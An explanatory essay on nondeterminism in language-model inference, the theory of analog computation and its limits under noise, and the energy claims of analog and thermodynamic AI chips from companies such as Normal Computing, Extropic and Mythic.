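A server running on graphics processors can return different results for the same request because the number of requests it handles together changes with how many people are using it. Its software then divides the sums differently, which changes the rounding. A common explanation was that the processors do many calculations in parallel and may finish them in a different order each time, but when Thinking Machines Lab repeated the same large multiplication on one, the results were identical to the last digit. The server can be deterministic if everyone's requests count as its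 input, but each user sees only their own.

Most rounding differences don't affect the text, because picking the most likely token removes them, much as a digital circuit restores 5.5 volts to five. But if two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one is picked. That token becomes part of the input for the rest of the reply, so replies to the same prompt can drift further apart.

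Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by rewriting three kinds of operation so that they add numbers in the same order however many requests arrive together. All 1,000 replies were then identical. The fix slowed generation. In a separate test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 replies took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one. The developers of SGLang, a widely used system for running language models, adopted the same approach, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

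Exact repeatability helps engineers find faults, because they can replay a failure. But it doesn't let anyone predict the model's reply before the first run, or its reply to a slightly different prompt. A model can also be random but easy to predict, such as one that outputs "Paris" 999 times in 1,000.

Users can sometimes manage without a forecast by letting the machine finish before anything depends on the result. For example, a user can read a model's e-mail before sending it. This is harder with an agent that negotiates by e-mail, because its next message depends on replies that don't exist yet.

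### Larger claims about intelligence and agency

*Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) combines chaos with Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system capable of arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. It argues that no algorithmic agent can work out, for every chaotic environment, how far ahead it can predict. To do so, the agent would have to check its forecasts at every future time, and that search might never end.

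But Ganguly's own formula for the prediction horizon sets an upper limit on that search whenever the agent knows the growth rate and its starting error. For the map 4x(1 − x) and an error of 2^−50, the limit is about 50 steps. There may well be no single method that works for every possible environment but, as with Rice's theorem, this doesn't rule out methods for particular cases. Weather forecasters, for example, learn how far ahead they can predict by comparing old forecasts with the weather that followed. Ganguly also suggests that finite prediction limits may cause long chains of reasoning in language models to go wrong, but offers this as an illustration, without experimental evidence.

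*Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (Azadi, 2025) makes unpredictability a condition of being an agent. The argument depends on a faulty definition, which counts a process as irreducible if the shortest description of its output, given the input, is about as long as the number of steps in the process. But "run this rule on this input" is always a short description. The row that Rule 30 produces after a billion steps can be specified with only the rule, the starting cell and the number one billion, which takes 30 binary digits to write. No long run of a fixed rule could meet Azadi's definition, so it excludes the processes it was meant to capture.

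A separate problem with Azadi's main theorem is that Azadi shows only that someone could build an autonomous system to run any program, but infers that every autonomous system has undecidable behaviour. The paper calls a system autonomous if it has internal states that don't depend only on its current input, generates some of its actions from them, and can both sense and change its surroundings. An earlier theorem in the paper also requires that the system can pursue arbitrary goals, but the main theorem doesn't. A robot vacuum cleaner that remembers the layout of a flat meets the paper's three conditions for autonomy, though it may be able to do nothing but clean floors.

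Azadi also claims that AI systems can never have genuine agency. The three conditions don't support this, because an AI agent with memory and tools appears to meet them. Azadi relies instead on the biologist Johannes Jaeger. Unpredictability is also a poor sign of agency. Rule 30's centre column is extremely hard to predict, but the automaton has no goals. A good sheepdog has goals, yet the shepherd can be fairly sure that it will bring in the sheep, even without knowing which route it will take.

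## Whether analog machines can do what digital ones cannot

Undecidability and computational irreducibility limit what people can predict about ordinary digital programs. If analog machines could compute things that no digital program can, they would raise a further problem, because no digital computer could simulate them. A more modest claim is that analog machines compute the same things as digital ones but use less time or energy. Neither claim implies the other. A calculator is much faster than an abacus, but a patient person with a large enough abacus can do every sum the calculator can.

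### Shannon's model of the differential analyser

In 1941 Claude Shannon, who later founded information theory, published a mathematical model of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's differential analyser. According to *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation*, he was then working on the machine to pay for his studies. His model has four kinds of unit. One supplies a constant, and the others add, multiply or integrate. The user can connect any finite number of units, including in loops. The output is a quantity that changes with time.

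Two integrators are enough to make a sine wave. The first integrator's output, z, goes into the second, and the second's output, y, goes back into the first with its sign reversed. This gives the equations y′ = z and z′ = −y. If y starts at 0 and z at 1, then y is sin t and z is cos t. Every such circuit corresponds to a set of equations in which each quantity's rate of change is a polynomial, meaning it combines the quantities only by adding and multiplying. Ulmann and colleagues note that mathematicians needed several decades, and several corrections to Shannon's original claim, to make this correspondence exact.

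The model is weaker than a digital computer if the circuit must output f(t) at time t. Under that rule, no circuit can produce some ordinary functions, such as the gamma function, which extends the factorials to fractions. Digital computers don't work to this rule. They take an input, and the longer they run, the more accurate the answer can be. An analog user can do the same by setting the input as a starting voltage and waiting for another voltage to settle towards the answer. The gamma function then becomes computable. For functions on a bounded interval, the circuits can then compute exactly those that a Turing machine can compute to any accuracy. The equations that imitate a Turing machine need only fractions as constants.

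### A weight with infinitely many digits

Siegelmann and Sontag (1994), in *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, studied neural networks with loops and a fixed number of units. Each unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs, except that a negative sum becomes 0 and a sum above 1 becomes 1. If all the weights are rational numbers, these networks can compute exactly what Turing machines can. If the weights can be any real numbers, then for every yes-or-no question about strings of binary digits, including the halting problem, there is a network that answers it correctly, though it may need exponential time. Such a network needs only one irrational weight, if that weight is suitably chosen.

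A simpler example shows where the extra power comes from. Number all computer programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let w be a decimal whose nth digit is 1 if program n halts and 0 if it runs forever, so w might begin 0.1101…. Multiplying w by ten and dropping the whole number brings the second digit to the front, and repeating this brings up the third. A machine that holds w exactly can therefore find whether any program halts by shifting and reading digits. The answers are already in w, so the machine doesn't work them out, and someone would first have to solve the halting problem to put them there.

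Siegelmann and Sontag's network uses the same trick. The base-9 digits of one special weight encode a logic circuit for each length of input, and about 1,000 units find the right circuit and run it. The weight contains only the digits 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, which leaves gaps between the possible values, so the network can read the next digit without having to distinguish two almost equal numbers. But an error in the weight grows ninefold with each digit the network reads.

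They also prove that in a run of T steps, only the first cT binary digits of each weight can affect the result, where c is a constant. A digital computer given those digits would produce the same answer, but no program can supply the right digits for runs of every length.

Balcázar, Gavaldà and Siegelmann (1997), in *Computational Power of Neural Networks*, measured the information in a weight by the length of the shortest description from which a program can produce its digits. They found an endless series of levels of information, with networks at each level able to solve more problems than those at the level below. The digits of w contain less information than they seem to. No general method can find how many programs in a list halt, but suppose someone knew that exactly 600 of the first 1,000 do. They could run all 1,000 side by side until 600 had stopped, and conclude that the other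 400 never would. The number 600 takes ten binary digits to write, while the separate answers take 1,000.

The logician Martin Davis (2002), in *Precision and Turing-computability*, called this work "quite misleading". He argued that the weights are in effect inputs, though Siegelmann does not describe them that way, and that uncomputable inputs unsurprisingly give uncomputable outputs. He also pointed out that the networks gain nothing from real weights whose digits a program can compute. A network with π as a weight, for example, could do only what a digital computer can, even though π is irrational.

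Siegelmann and Sontag defended real weights by comparing them to physical constants such as the stiffness of a spring, which affects how the spring moves whether or not anyone can measure or compute it exactly. But they conceded that over any finite time, a fraction close enough to the true value would give the same visible behaviour, and every computation that produces an answer takes a finite time. Even if a spring's stiffness had uncomputable digits, there would be no reason to expect them to encode the answers to the halting problem. An experiment could not prove that they did, because it could check only a finite number of answers, and an ordinary program could give the same answers from a stored list.

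*Definability as Hypercomputational Effect* describes Davis's general position as hard to maintain, and quotes Philip Welch's remark that logical proofs against such machines "may be akin to proofs that fairies are logically impossible". Nobody has proved that nature contains no uncomputable process. But building a machine on one would require finding the process and a way to read it, and the neural network model provides neither.

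### What is left after noise

In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, Maass and Orponen asked what happens to such networks if their values are slightly unreliable. In their model, the values stay within a fixed range, and at each step noise moves them according to a reasonably smooth probability distribution. The machine's chance of being right must exceed one half by some fixed amount.

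Under these conditions, even the slightest noise reduces the machine to the power of a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and no other memory. Unlimited time and arbitrary real weights don't help. Roughly speaking, noise blurs neighbouring values, so a bounded range holds only a finite number that later steps can reliably tell apart. A finite automaton can check whether a string contains an even number of 1s, because it only has to remember "even" or "odd", but it can't check whether strings of every length contain as many 1s as 0s, because it would have to count without limit.

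The kind of noise matters as well as its size. Maass and Orponen give the example of noise that changes a value x to something very close to −x. Although this moves many values a long way, it seems to do less harm than noise that moves x to a random point in a somewhat wider neighbourhood around x, presumably because the rest of the machine can compensate for a reliable change of sign. They also prove that the limit is tight. For every finite automaton that reads strings over a two-symbol alphabet, some neural network does the same job without error as long as the noise stays below a certain bound.

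A digital computer with a fixed amount of memory is also a finite automaton, so noise removes the analog machine's supposed advantage without making it inferior in principle. The practical difference is that engineers can give a digital computer more memory by adding cells, but they have to reduce the noise in an analog machine of fixed size to give it more distinguishable states. Blanc and Bournez (2024), in *The complexity of computing in continuous time*, prove a version of this for differential equations, in which precision corresponds exactly to memory in a digital computer.

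### Measuring speed by distance

Analog machines might still solve the same problems in far fewer steps, but clock time is a poor measure of this. Turning up a setting on the integrators makes the whole computation run faster. Typical modern analog computers run between 100 and 10,000 times faster than the basic rate of one unit of problem time per second, and some single-chip machines run more than a million times faster. On paper, a mathematician can even compress an endless computation into one second. If only clock time counted, an analog machine could then solve every solvable problem in the same short time. *Computing with Polynomial Ordinary Differential Equations* (2016) explains that some of the machine's quantities have to become enormous in exchange.

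*Polynomial Time Corresponds to Solutions of Polynomial Ordinary Differential Equations* (Bournez, Graça and Pouly, 2016) instead measures the length of the path that the quantities trace out. In the sine-wave circuit, the point with coordinates z and y moves round a circle of radius 1, and each lap has length 2π at any speed. To answer a yes-or-no question with such a system, the user encodes the question in the starting values and watches one variable. The answer is yes if the variable reaches 1 and no if it reaches −1, and while it is between those values the system is still computing.

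A problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. Bournez and colleagues proved that a digital computer can solve a problem in polynomial time exactly when one of these analog systems can solve it along a path of polynomial length. Earlier, *Quantum Analogue Computing* (2010) had called it an open question whether analog computers could simulate digital ones efficiently.

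Shannon's kind of machine therefore can't make a problem easy if it takes a digital computer exponential time. It can still be a thousand times faster or more economical, since the theorem doesn't rule out differences of that size. The theorem applies only to equations built from sums and products, and Bournez and colleagues say they don't know whether it holds for more general ones.

### The price of another bit

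The cost of an analog computation depends heavily on how accurate it has to be. Many analog circuits hold a value as a voltage on a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. The random motion of electrons makes this voltage fluctuate by about

√(kT/C)

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and C is the capacitance. At room temperature, kT is about 4.1 × 10^−21 joules. For a capacitor of one picofarad (10^−12 farads), the fluctuation is about 64 microvolts. If the voltage can range over one volt, there is room for about 15,500 steps of that size, which is nearly 2^14. The capacitor therefore holds about 14 bits.

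Noise falls with the square root of capacitance, so halving it to gain a 15th bit takes four times the capacitance and four times the energy to charge it. By the same rule, 20 bits need about 4,000 picofarads, and 32 bits need about 0.07 farads, nearly 70 billion times as much as 14 bits. A digital machine that goes from 14 bits to 32 needs only 18 more wires and a somewhat longer adding circuit.

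The same arithmetic applies to Siegelmann and Sontag's special weight. Their example of the code, a circuit of four logic gates, takes 26 digits in base 9. Storing that many digits as a voltage between zero and one volt would need a capacitor of about 10^29 farads, which at one volt would hold roughly the energy the Sun gives off in four minutes. A digital memory can hold the same digits in 83 bits.

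Besides thermal noise, analog machines have errors because no two components are exactly alike. An article in ACM Queue explains that engineers can reduce this mismatch by making the components larger, which uses more power. They can also measure the mismatch and correct for it, but they can't correct for thermal noise this way.

Analog circuits do better than digital ones when a rough answer is enough. Two currents that flow into the same wire add up by themselves, while a digital adder needs many transistors. Murmann (2021), in *Mixed-Signal Computing for Deep Neural Network Inference*, estimates that analog circuits typically do better at the multiplying and adding that neural networks need when the required precision is below about eight bits.

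### Many rough parts instead of one precise one

In *Analog Versus Digital*, Sarpeshkar (1998) compared the resources that analog and digital machines use and concluded that a mixture of the two is the most efficient. The mixture spreads the work over many wires, each with only moderate precision. Sarpeshkar thought the brain probably computes this way, and that this helps explain how it runs on 12 watts.

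Sarpeshkar's *Analog synthetic biology* (2014) later compared analog and digital ways of adding two numbers in living yeast cells. The analog method uses two genes that make the same protein, so the amounts add up automatically, and a more precise answer requires more molecules but no more genes. The digital method represents each binary digit by the presence or near-absence of a protein. Adding N-bit numbers this way requires 17N − 7 separate protein signals, or 129 for eight bits and 163 for ten.

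In this calculation, the analog method uses less energy up to nearly ten bits and fewer protein molecules up to nearly eight. Above those points the digital method uses less, although at ten bits either method would use almost all of the cell's energy supply. The crossover depends on the task and on assumptions about the cell. For example, the energy crossover would fall to about seven bits if the digital signals could work with a tenth as many molecules. But Sarpeshkar argues that there is always a crossover, because the analog method's use of energy and molecules grows exponentially with the number of bits and the digital method's doesn't.

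The same rule explains the advantage of a mixture. If each extra bit multiplies the resources needed by four, a single analog unit with 16-bit precision needs 4^16, or about 4.3 billion, in arbitrary units. Four 4-bit units together need 4 × 4^4, or 1,024. They must also pass carries to one another, as people do when they add in columns, but this takes few resources by comparison. Sarpeshkar describes an experimental chip that adds 16-bit numbers in this way.

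Combining analog and digital parts can also improve an answer over time. Suppose an analog circuit solves 3x = 1 but always gives an answer 10% too low. Its first answer is 0.3. A digital computer multiplies this by 3 to get 0.9, which is 0.1 short of 1, so the analog circuit now solves 3x = 0.1 and gives 0.03. The next round adds 0.003, for a total of 0.333. Each round adds a correct digit, even though the circuit's answers are still 10% too low. Ulmann and colleagues describe the same approach for large systems of equations, with analog components that hold only about four bits.

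### Why errors build up in one machine and not the other

Precision is harder to keep when a calculation has many stages. If each stage of an analog circuit adds independent noise of 64 microvolts, some of the errors cancel, but the total after 100 stages is still about 640 microvolts, and the signal has lost more than three of its 14 bits. Errors in the same direction are worse. If every stage makes the signal 1% too small, only 37% of it is left after 100 stages.

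Digital circuits avoid this by restoring the signal at every stage. Suppose 0 volts stands for a 0 and 1 volt for a 1, each stage adds noise of about 0.1 volts, and the next stage reads anything above 0.5 volts as a 1. If the noise follows a bell curve, each stage misreads a digit about three times in ten million. Because each stage passes on a clean 0 or 1, the chance of an error over 100 stages is about one in 35,000. Without restoration, the noise would build up to about one volt, and the last stage would misread the digit 31% of the time.

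Restoration works in a digital circuit because the values between 0 and 1 have no meaning, so the circuit can safely discard them. An analog circuit cannot discard them because they carry its information. A digital wire carries one bit reliably by leaving most of its information capacity unused.

Analog designers can borrow this method by restoring signals only at certain points. Sarpeshkar notes that analog systems also use feedback, averaging and thresholds to make their final outputs reliable, even though the intermediate signals are not.

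### Why neural networks tolerate rough arithmetic

Neural networks suit analog hardware partly because each unit adds up many inputs, whose independent errors partly cancel. Murmann describes a circuit that adds 256 products, each either 0 or 1, on one wire. With a one-volt supply, each product changes the voltage by about four millivolts. Simulations suggest that the network still works with a random error about that large, some 60 times the thermal noise on a one-picofarad capacitor. If the circuit's capacitors differ from one another by about 1%, the wire could add up 10,000 products before the combined error became as large as a single product.

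Choosing the highest score also removes most small errors. If a network scores a picture 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", errors of 0.05 in both scores don't change the answer. Engineers can make a network even more tolerant of errors by adding noise during training, which favours weights that work despite it. Murmann reports that trained networks can often work with four bits or fewer.

Training needs more precision than running a trained network, and in 2021 Murmann put the minimum at about eight bits. Training makes many small changes to the weights, and a change smaller than the hardware's smallest step may be lost. Even a trained network can tolerate only so much noise, because noise can change which of two nearly equal scores is higher, as rounding differences do in language models.

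### What noise adds to unpredictability

Noise makes an analog machine's behaviour vary in a way that nobody can replay. The chaotic rule 4x(1 − x), for example, doubles small errors at each step on average. If an analog circuit with 14-bit precision applied this rule, two runs from the same setting would be unrelated after about 14 steps. Quadrupling the capacitance would add one step, so reaching 28 steps would require a capacitor about 270 million times larger.

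The pattern of variation is often easy to predict. If engineers know how large the noise is and how it behaves, they can simulate the circuit on a digital computer and add random numbers that vary in the same way. The simulation won't match any particular run, but it will show how often each outcome occurs.

Noise does produce something uncomputable in one narrow sense. Balcázar and colleagues point out that an endless series of fair coin tosses will, with probability 1, give a sequence that no shorter description can capture, so no program could print it. But nobody chose the sequence, and it doesn't solve the halting problem or answer any other question. A digital computer can also produce such a sequence if it has a component that measures electrical noise.

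## Analog and noise-driven chips for AI

Thermodynamic computing uses electrical noise to calculate, whereas engineers usually use energy to keep noise from disturbing a calculation. Its designers set up a physical system so that its random fluctuations, or the path it takes as it settles, give the answer to a problem. Several companies hope to run AI on such machines, or on other analog hardware, with far less energy than digital chips need. By late 2026 they had built small devices, simulated larger ones on digital computers and estimated how much energy the larger ones would save. These machines also test the arguments of Dyson and Conrad in practice, because engineers have had to find ways to tell the machines what to do.

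### Inverting a matrix with random voltages

The New York company Normal Computing built a circuit board that inverts matrices by measuring random voltages. *Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications* (Melanson, Abu Khater and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. A matrix is a table of numbers. Multiplying by a matrix and then by its inverse changes nothing, just like multiplying by 5 and then by 1/5. Programs that fit curves to data often need to invert matrices.

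A single capacitor already computes reciprocals. Thermal noise makes its voltage fluctuate by about √(kT/C), so the square of the voltage averages kT/C, and doubling the capacitance C halves that average. The same relation holds for a network of capacitors if a matrix of capacitances takes the place of C. The board uses this in four steps:

1. A digital computer sets switches on the board so that the capacitances represent the user's matrix.
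2. Noise drives the circuit until its fluctuations settle into a steady pattern.
3. The board measures all the voltages thousands of times.
4. The computer multiplies the voltages in pairs and averages each product over all the measurements. The table of averages is proportional to the inverse.

Suppose two circuits each have a capacitance of 1, and a further capacitance of 1 connects them. Each diagonal entry of the matrix is a circuit's own capacitance plus the connecting one, or 2, and the other two entries are −1. The inverse has 2/3 on the diagonal and 1/3 elsewhere. In suitable units, the square of each voltage therefore averages 2/3, and the product of the two voltages averages 1/3. This average is positive because the connection makes the voltages tend to rise and fall together.

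The real board has eight resonators (circuits in which current swings back and forth between a capacitor and a coil) and a coupling for each of the 28 pairs. With 12,000 measurements, it approximated the inverses of a four-by-four and an eight-by-eight matrix well. If the measurements are independent, 12,000 of them estimate each average square to within about 1.3%, and halving that error takes four times as many measurements. The board's error never fell to zero, and Melanson and colleagues think this is partly because the capacitors differed slightly from their labelled values.

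According to Quanta Magazine's *Thermodynamic Computers Go With the (Energy) Flow*, the circuit's natural noise was too weak to drive the computation, so the engineers injected extra noise, which took energy. A digital chip generated this noise by shifting 16-bit numbers according to a fixed rule. Anyone who knew the rule and the starting numbers could have predicted the whole sequence.

Melanson and colleagues also modelled a larger machine that would draw random samples from a distribution the user chooses. In their model, it becomes faster than an Nvidia graphics processor at about 3,000 resonators. At 10,000, it is about ten times faster and uses about a tenth of the energy. Nobody has built such a machine. Connecting every pair of 3,000 resonators would take about 4.5 million couplings. The model also assumes components with 16-bit precision, while each resonator's own capacitance on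 the existing board has only four possible values.

According to Quanta Magazine, Normal's next machine, CN101, uses digital processing, which the company finds easier to scale up than its analog circuit. The British research agency ARIA presented CN101 in *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026).

### Networks of noisy units

Inverting a matrix is a linear task, but a neural network also needs units that respond nonlinearly. Stephen Whitelam and Corneel Casert, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, simulated such units on a digital computer. Each unit is a fluctuating quantity, such as a voltage, that a force pulls back towards zero. In one version of the design, the force at a distance x from zero is 2x + 4x³ in suitable units. Without noise, an input of 6 holds the unit at x = 1, and an input of 36 holds it at x = 2. The response therefore flattens out as the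 input grows, which lets a network of such units do more than linear algebra.

A network of these simulated units correctly classified 93% of a standard set of handwritten digits, according to a summary by the laboratory's Molecular Foundry. Whitelam and Casert read the answer at a fixed time, without waiting for the system to reach equilibrium, which can take an unpredictable amount of time. They found the couplings with an evolutionary algorithm. Berkeley Lab says this took more than a trillion simulated runs on 96 graphics processors.

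Whitelam later found a method that needs much less computation, taking fewer than a million simulated runs. In *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent*, Whitelam (2025) reports that the resulting network got 92.0% of the digits right when its outputs were averaged over ten runs, and 91.7% on single runs. So although noise drives every run, it rarely changes the answer. An ordinary digital network with the same number of units got 97.3%.

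*Generative Thermodynamic Computing* (Whitelam, 2025) simulates a machine that draws digits. Training starts with a picture of a digit on 784 units, one for each pixel, and lets noise gradually destroy it. For each small step of this decay, the program calculates how likely the network would be to take that step in reverse, then adjusts the couplings between units to make the reversal more likely. After training, the network starts from noise and drifts towards something that looks like a digit. Whitelam used only three training pictures, and some of the results were blends of different digits. The simulated machine gave off about 2,900 kT of heat per picture. Whitelam estimates that a small digital network would use at least 5 × 10^14 kT, over 100 billion times as much. He told Quanta Magazine that thermodynamic designs so far are only as capable as small neural networks from around 1990.

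The startup Extropic has built chips from p-bits, circuits that flip randomly between 0 and 1 with adjustable odds. In a network of p-bits, each p-bit's odds depend on the weighted sum of its neighbours' values. In the usual design, a sum of 0 gives a 50% chance of a 1, and a sum of 2 gives an 88% chance. Positive weights make neighbouring p-bits tend to agree, so the weights determine which patterns appear most often. If training has made pictures of shoes the most likely patterns, the chip generates pictures of shoes.

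Extropic's *Thermodynamic Hardware* describes X0, a prototype chip from early 2025 that samples from simple, programmable probability distributions. Extropic's *Inside X0 and XTR-0* (2025) presents a platform that connects X0 chips to a conventional processor. The company plans a much larger product, the Z1 card, with more than four million p-bits. In summer 2026, Extropic (2026) listed the Z1 chip as at tapeout, when a finished design goes to the factory, and planned early access for 2027. Until then, customers can use a digital simulation of the chip.

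In October 2025, Extropic's *thermodynamic computing from zero to one* announced energy savings of "orders of magnitude" for both its existing sampling circuits and a new image-generating algorithm. The company's best-known figure, a 10,000-fold saving, is for the algorithm. It comes from modelling how a larger chip would generate simple pictures, so no one has yet measured it on a finished machine.

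### Coupled oscillators

Another approach uses oscillators, which are circuits that repeat the same cycle. An oscillator's phase is its position in the cycle, like the position of a hand on a clock. Two coupled oscillators can speed each other up or slow each other down. In the standard equation, named after the physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto, the effect is proportional to the sine of the angle between the hands. A positive coupling draws the hands together, and a negative one pushes them apart until they point in opposite directions. With thousands of oscillators, the couplings together determine the pattern of phases that emerges.

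Unconventional AI's *Un-0* is an image generator that works this way. It starts with random phases, lets the oscillators act on one another and decodes the resulting pattern into a picture. The oscillators exist only in software, which simulates hardware that nobody has built, as The Next Web points out. According to SiliconANGLE, there are six versions, with between 1,024 and 16,384 oscillators. Training adjusts the oscillators' frequencies and how strongly they affect one another. SiliconANGLE contrasts this with the usual adjustment of weights, but the coupling strengths are effectively weights.

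Live Science's *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient* reports that the company tested Un-0 on two standard collections of photographs using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones. The company says the results are comparable to those of the best digital image generators, such as Stable Diffusion, but the pictures are at most 64 pixels wide. The headline's thousandfold energy saving is a projection for future chips.

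Wang (2026), in *Generative Models on Analog Hardware with Dynamics*, simulated a design that should be easier to build. It has 3,136 oscillators in a grid, each coupled to only 24 others. The couplings change three times while the machine generates a picture. The design scored 27.6 on handwritten digits and 80.8 on small pictures of clothes. Coarse 4-bit couplings and a little noise did little harm, giving scores of 29.1 and 75.1. With four times as much noise, the scores rose to 54.5 and 90.4. Wang also ran Extropic's published model on the same tasks, with three p-bits per pixel to represent shades of grey, and it scored 107.8 and 112.8.

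Wang bases the energy estimate on a real 460-milliwatt chip with 1,440 oscillators, each with an average of eight couplings. Scaling that power up to the simulated design gives about 2.3 watts. Generating one image would take ten microseconds and so use about 23 microjoules. Wang compares this with estimates of 7 to 79 millijoules for digital generators, at least 300 times as much.

### Multiplying inside the memory

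The American company Mythic sells analog AI chips that store a neural network's weights in flash memory cells and use each cell as an adjustable resistor. The current through a cell is its conductance times the voltage across it, so the cell multiplies an input by a weight. Currents from many cells add up on a shared wire. For example, inputs of 0.5 and 0.2 volts to cells with conductances of 2 and 3 microsiemens produce a total of 1.6 microamps. Because the weights stay in the cells, the chip saves the energy a digital chip spends fetching them from memory.

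Mythic says its M1076 chip holds up to 80 million weights and performs up to 25 trillion operations a second on three to four watts. If the company counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations, as chip makers usually do, the pair takes about 0.3 picojoules (a picojoule is 10^−12 joules). That is about a third of the one picojoule that Whitelam assumes for a digital chip, a much smaller advantage than the advantages estimated for machines that nobody has built.

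### Where the savings go

One reason for the difference is the energy needed to move data in and out. Whitelam's figure for the image generator includes the heat from the fluctuating units but not the energy needed to read the picture. In Normal's model of a larger machine, reading each resonator ten million times a second takes 0.005 milliwatts, or half a picojoule per reading. At that rate, reading 784 pixels takes about 390 picojoules. The digital network in Whitelam's comparison uses about 2.2 microjoules, so the energy advantage falls from a factor of over 100 billion to about 5,600.

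The digit classifier would save much less energy, because the digital network it replaces uses only about 0.026 microjoules per picture. Whitelam estimates that a physical version would use less than a ten-millionth of that. But if loading each of the 784 pixels and reading each of the ten outputs takes half a picojoule, the saving is only about 67-fold. That would still be well worth having if the machine were as accurate as the digital network.

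Estimates also depend on the digital machine that researchers choose for comparison. Whitelam's digital image generator uses about 2.2 microjoules per picture, while Wang's digital examples use thousands of times more. Wang's oscillators, at 23 microjoules, would use about ten times as much energy as Whitelam's digital network. But Whitelam deliberately chose a small network and assumed that it would need only ten steps, so its pictures might be worse than Wang's. Neither estimate holds the quality of the pictures constant, as a fair comparison would have to.

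Digital chips are improving too. Whitelam's figure of one picojoule comes from a 2014 paper. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (August 2026) described the company's first chip for running trained models, which OpenAI says does more AI work per unit of power than existing hardware. Extropic's Z1 will have to compete with the digital chips of 2027 or later.

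Wiring makes analog machines hard to enlarge. Wang compares two oscillator chips of the same size and technology. The one that connects every oscillator to every other fits 30, while the one that connects only neighbours fits 560. In another chip that connects only neighbours, the oscillators take up less than 5% of the area, and couplings and wires take up most of the rest. These wiring limits undercut Conrad's argument that programmable machines waste most of their possible interactions. Each oscillator in Wang's own design affects only 24 of the other 3,135, or fewer than 1%, because physical connections take up space whether or not the machine is programmable.

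Analog weights can also drift. A flash cell slowly loses charge, and the resistance of many materials changes with temperature and age. An analog chip can't restore its weights to exact values the way digital memory can, so the owner has to recalibrate it from time to time or accept that it will get less accurate.

Analog hardware may be most useful when the data never needs converting. Microphones and chemical sensors produce analog signals, and *Beyond Silicon* notes that converting such signals to digital form and processing them can take most of a sensing system's energy. An analog network could monitor a sensor's signal for a wake-up word or a faulty bearing and switch on a digital chip only when it detected one. These tasks need only a rough answer, and the network can be small.

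### Training a machine that differs from its model

The usual way to train a neural network relies on an exact description of it. No one has such a description of an analog chip, so engineers have to deal with the difference between the chip and their model of it.

The simplest method is to train a simulation and copy the resulting settings to the hardware. Whitelam, Wang and Unconventional AI all train simulations. Whitelam's analog classifier uses a trained digital network as its specification. Training adjusts the classifier's couplings until its units move towards values similar to those in the digital network.

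*Beyond Silicon* calls the weakness of this approach the "reality gap". Training may exploit details of the simulation that the real device lacks, and the device will have noise and flaws that the simulation leaves out. Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues say in *Training of Physical Neural Networks* (2024) that adding random noise to the simulation is often enough if the device behaves fairly simply. Otherwise, engineers may have to measure each chip and adjust the simulation to match it. Whitelam suggests training in simulation, then using evolution on the physical device to correct for differences between components.

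In each step of physics-aware training, the real device processes the input, and the engineer measures the error in its output. The engineer then uses a digital model to estimate how to change the device's settings. Suppose that in the model, the output equals a weight w times the input, but the real device produces only 80% of that. If the engineer wants an output of 1 from an input of 1, training with the model alone would set w to 1, and the device would output 0.8.

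In physics-aware training, the engineer sees that the output of 0.8 is 0.2 too low. The model correctly predicts that a larger w will raise the output, so the engineer increases w by half the error, to 1.1, and the device outputs 0.88. The next step raises w to 1.16 and the output to 0.928. Eventually w reaches 1.25 and the output is 1, even though the model is still wrong about the device.

The model only has to get the direction of each adjustment roughly right. If it were so wrong that it lowered w when the output was too low, every step would increase the error. Momeni and colleagues report that the method has worked on optical, mechanical and electronic systems, including an optical one with 10,000 adjustable settings. The method is slow if the hardware takes a long time to change its settings, and a large, complicated device can be hard to model well enough.

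A more ambitious method has the material do the learning. In equilibrium propagation, for example, the engineer applies an input, lets the network settle, and records the state of each connection. The engineer then nudges the output towards the right answer and lets the network settle again. Each connection changes its strength according to the difference between its two states. This rule uses only local information, so no digital model has to calculate the effect of every connection.

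The device serves as its own model, so there is no reality gap, but noise and small differences between components still matter. If the nudge changes the voltage across a connection by three millivolts and noise changes it by five, most of the adjustment is random. A stronger nudge produces a clearer signal but makes the rule less accurate. In designs that use two copies of the network, one nudged and one not, any mismatch between the copies looks like an error to correct. Momeni and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no training method for physical networks had matched the scale and performance of the standard digital method.

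Engineers can also leave the material untrained. In reservoir computing, they feed a signal into a physical system with complicated behaviour and train only a simple digital calculation that interprets its response. *Beyond Silicon* mentions a bucket of water and the body of a soft robot as examples. Vibrations that represent different spoken words make different ripples in the water, and the digital part learns to match the ripples to the words. Engineers don't have to control the water or describe it exactly. But most of the ripples may be irrelevant to the task, so a reservoir may have to be much larger than a trained network to be equally accurate.

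### What the user can set

The bucket of water comes closest to the unprogrammed matter that Conrad wanted to exploit. Most of the other devices have settings that a digital computer controls. Normal's board has four possible capacitances for each of its eight resonators and three possible values for each of its 28 couplings, or about 1.5 × 10^18 combinations. A short formula gives the inverse that each combination should produce. The board is therefore programmable by Conrad's test, since a user can get a particular result by following a finite manual.

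Extropic is developing software for its chips, including a compiler that translates a programmer's code into a form the hardware can use. The programmer sets the odds but doesn't choose the next random sample, much like someone writing a roulette program, except that no one can replay the chip's noise. These chips had programming tools before the main product was ready, whereas Dyson expected analog networks to have no code through which anyone could control them.

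The learned couplings of a trained oscillator network are harder to interpret. In Wang's design, training specifies what the finished pictures should look like but not how the oscillators get there. They first move towards the average brightness of the training pictures and then spread out into distinct shapes, a path nobody planned. In Wang's tests on simpler tasks, the physical models did worse when training forced them to follow straight paths. As with the weights of a digital network, an engineer can read and change each of the 4-bit couplings but has no guide to which changes would fix a badly drawn 7.

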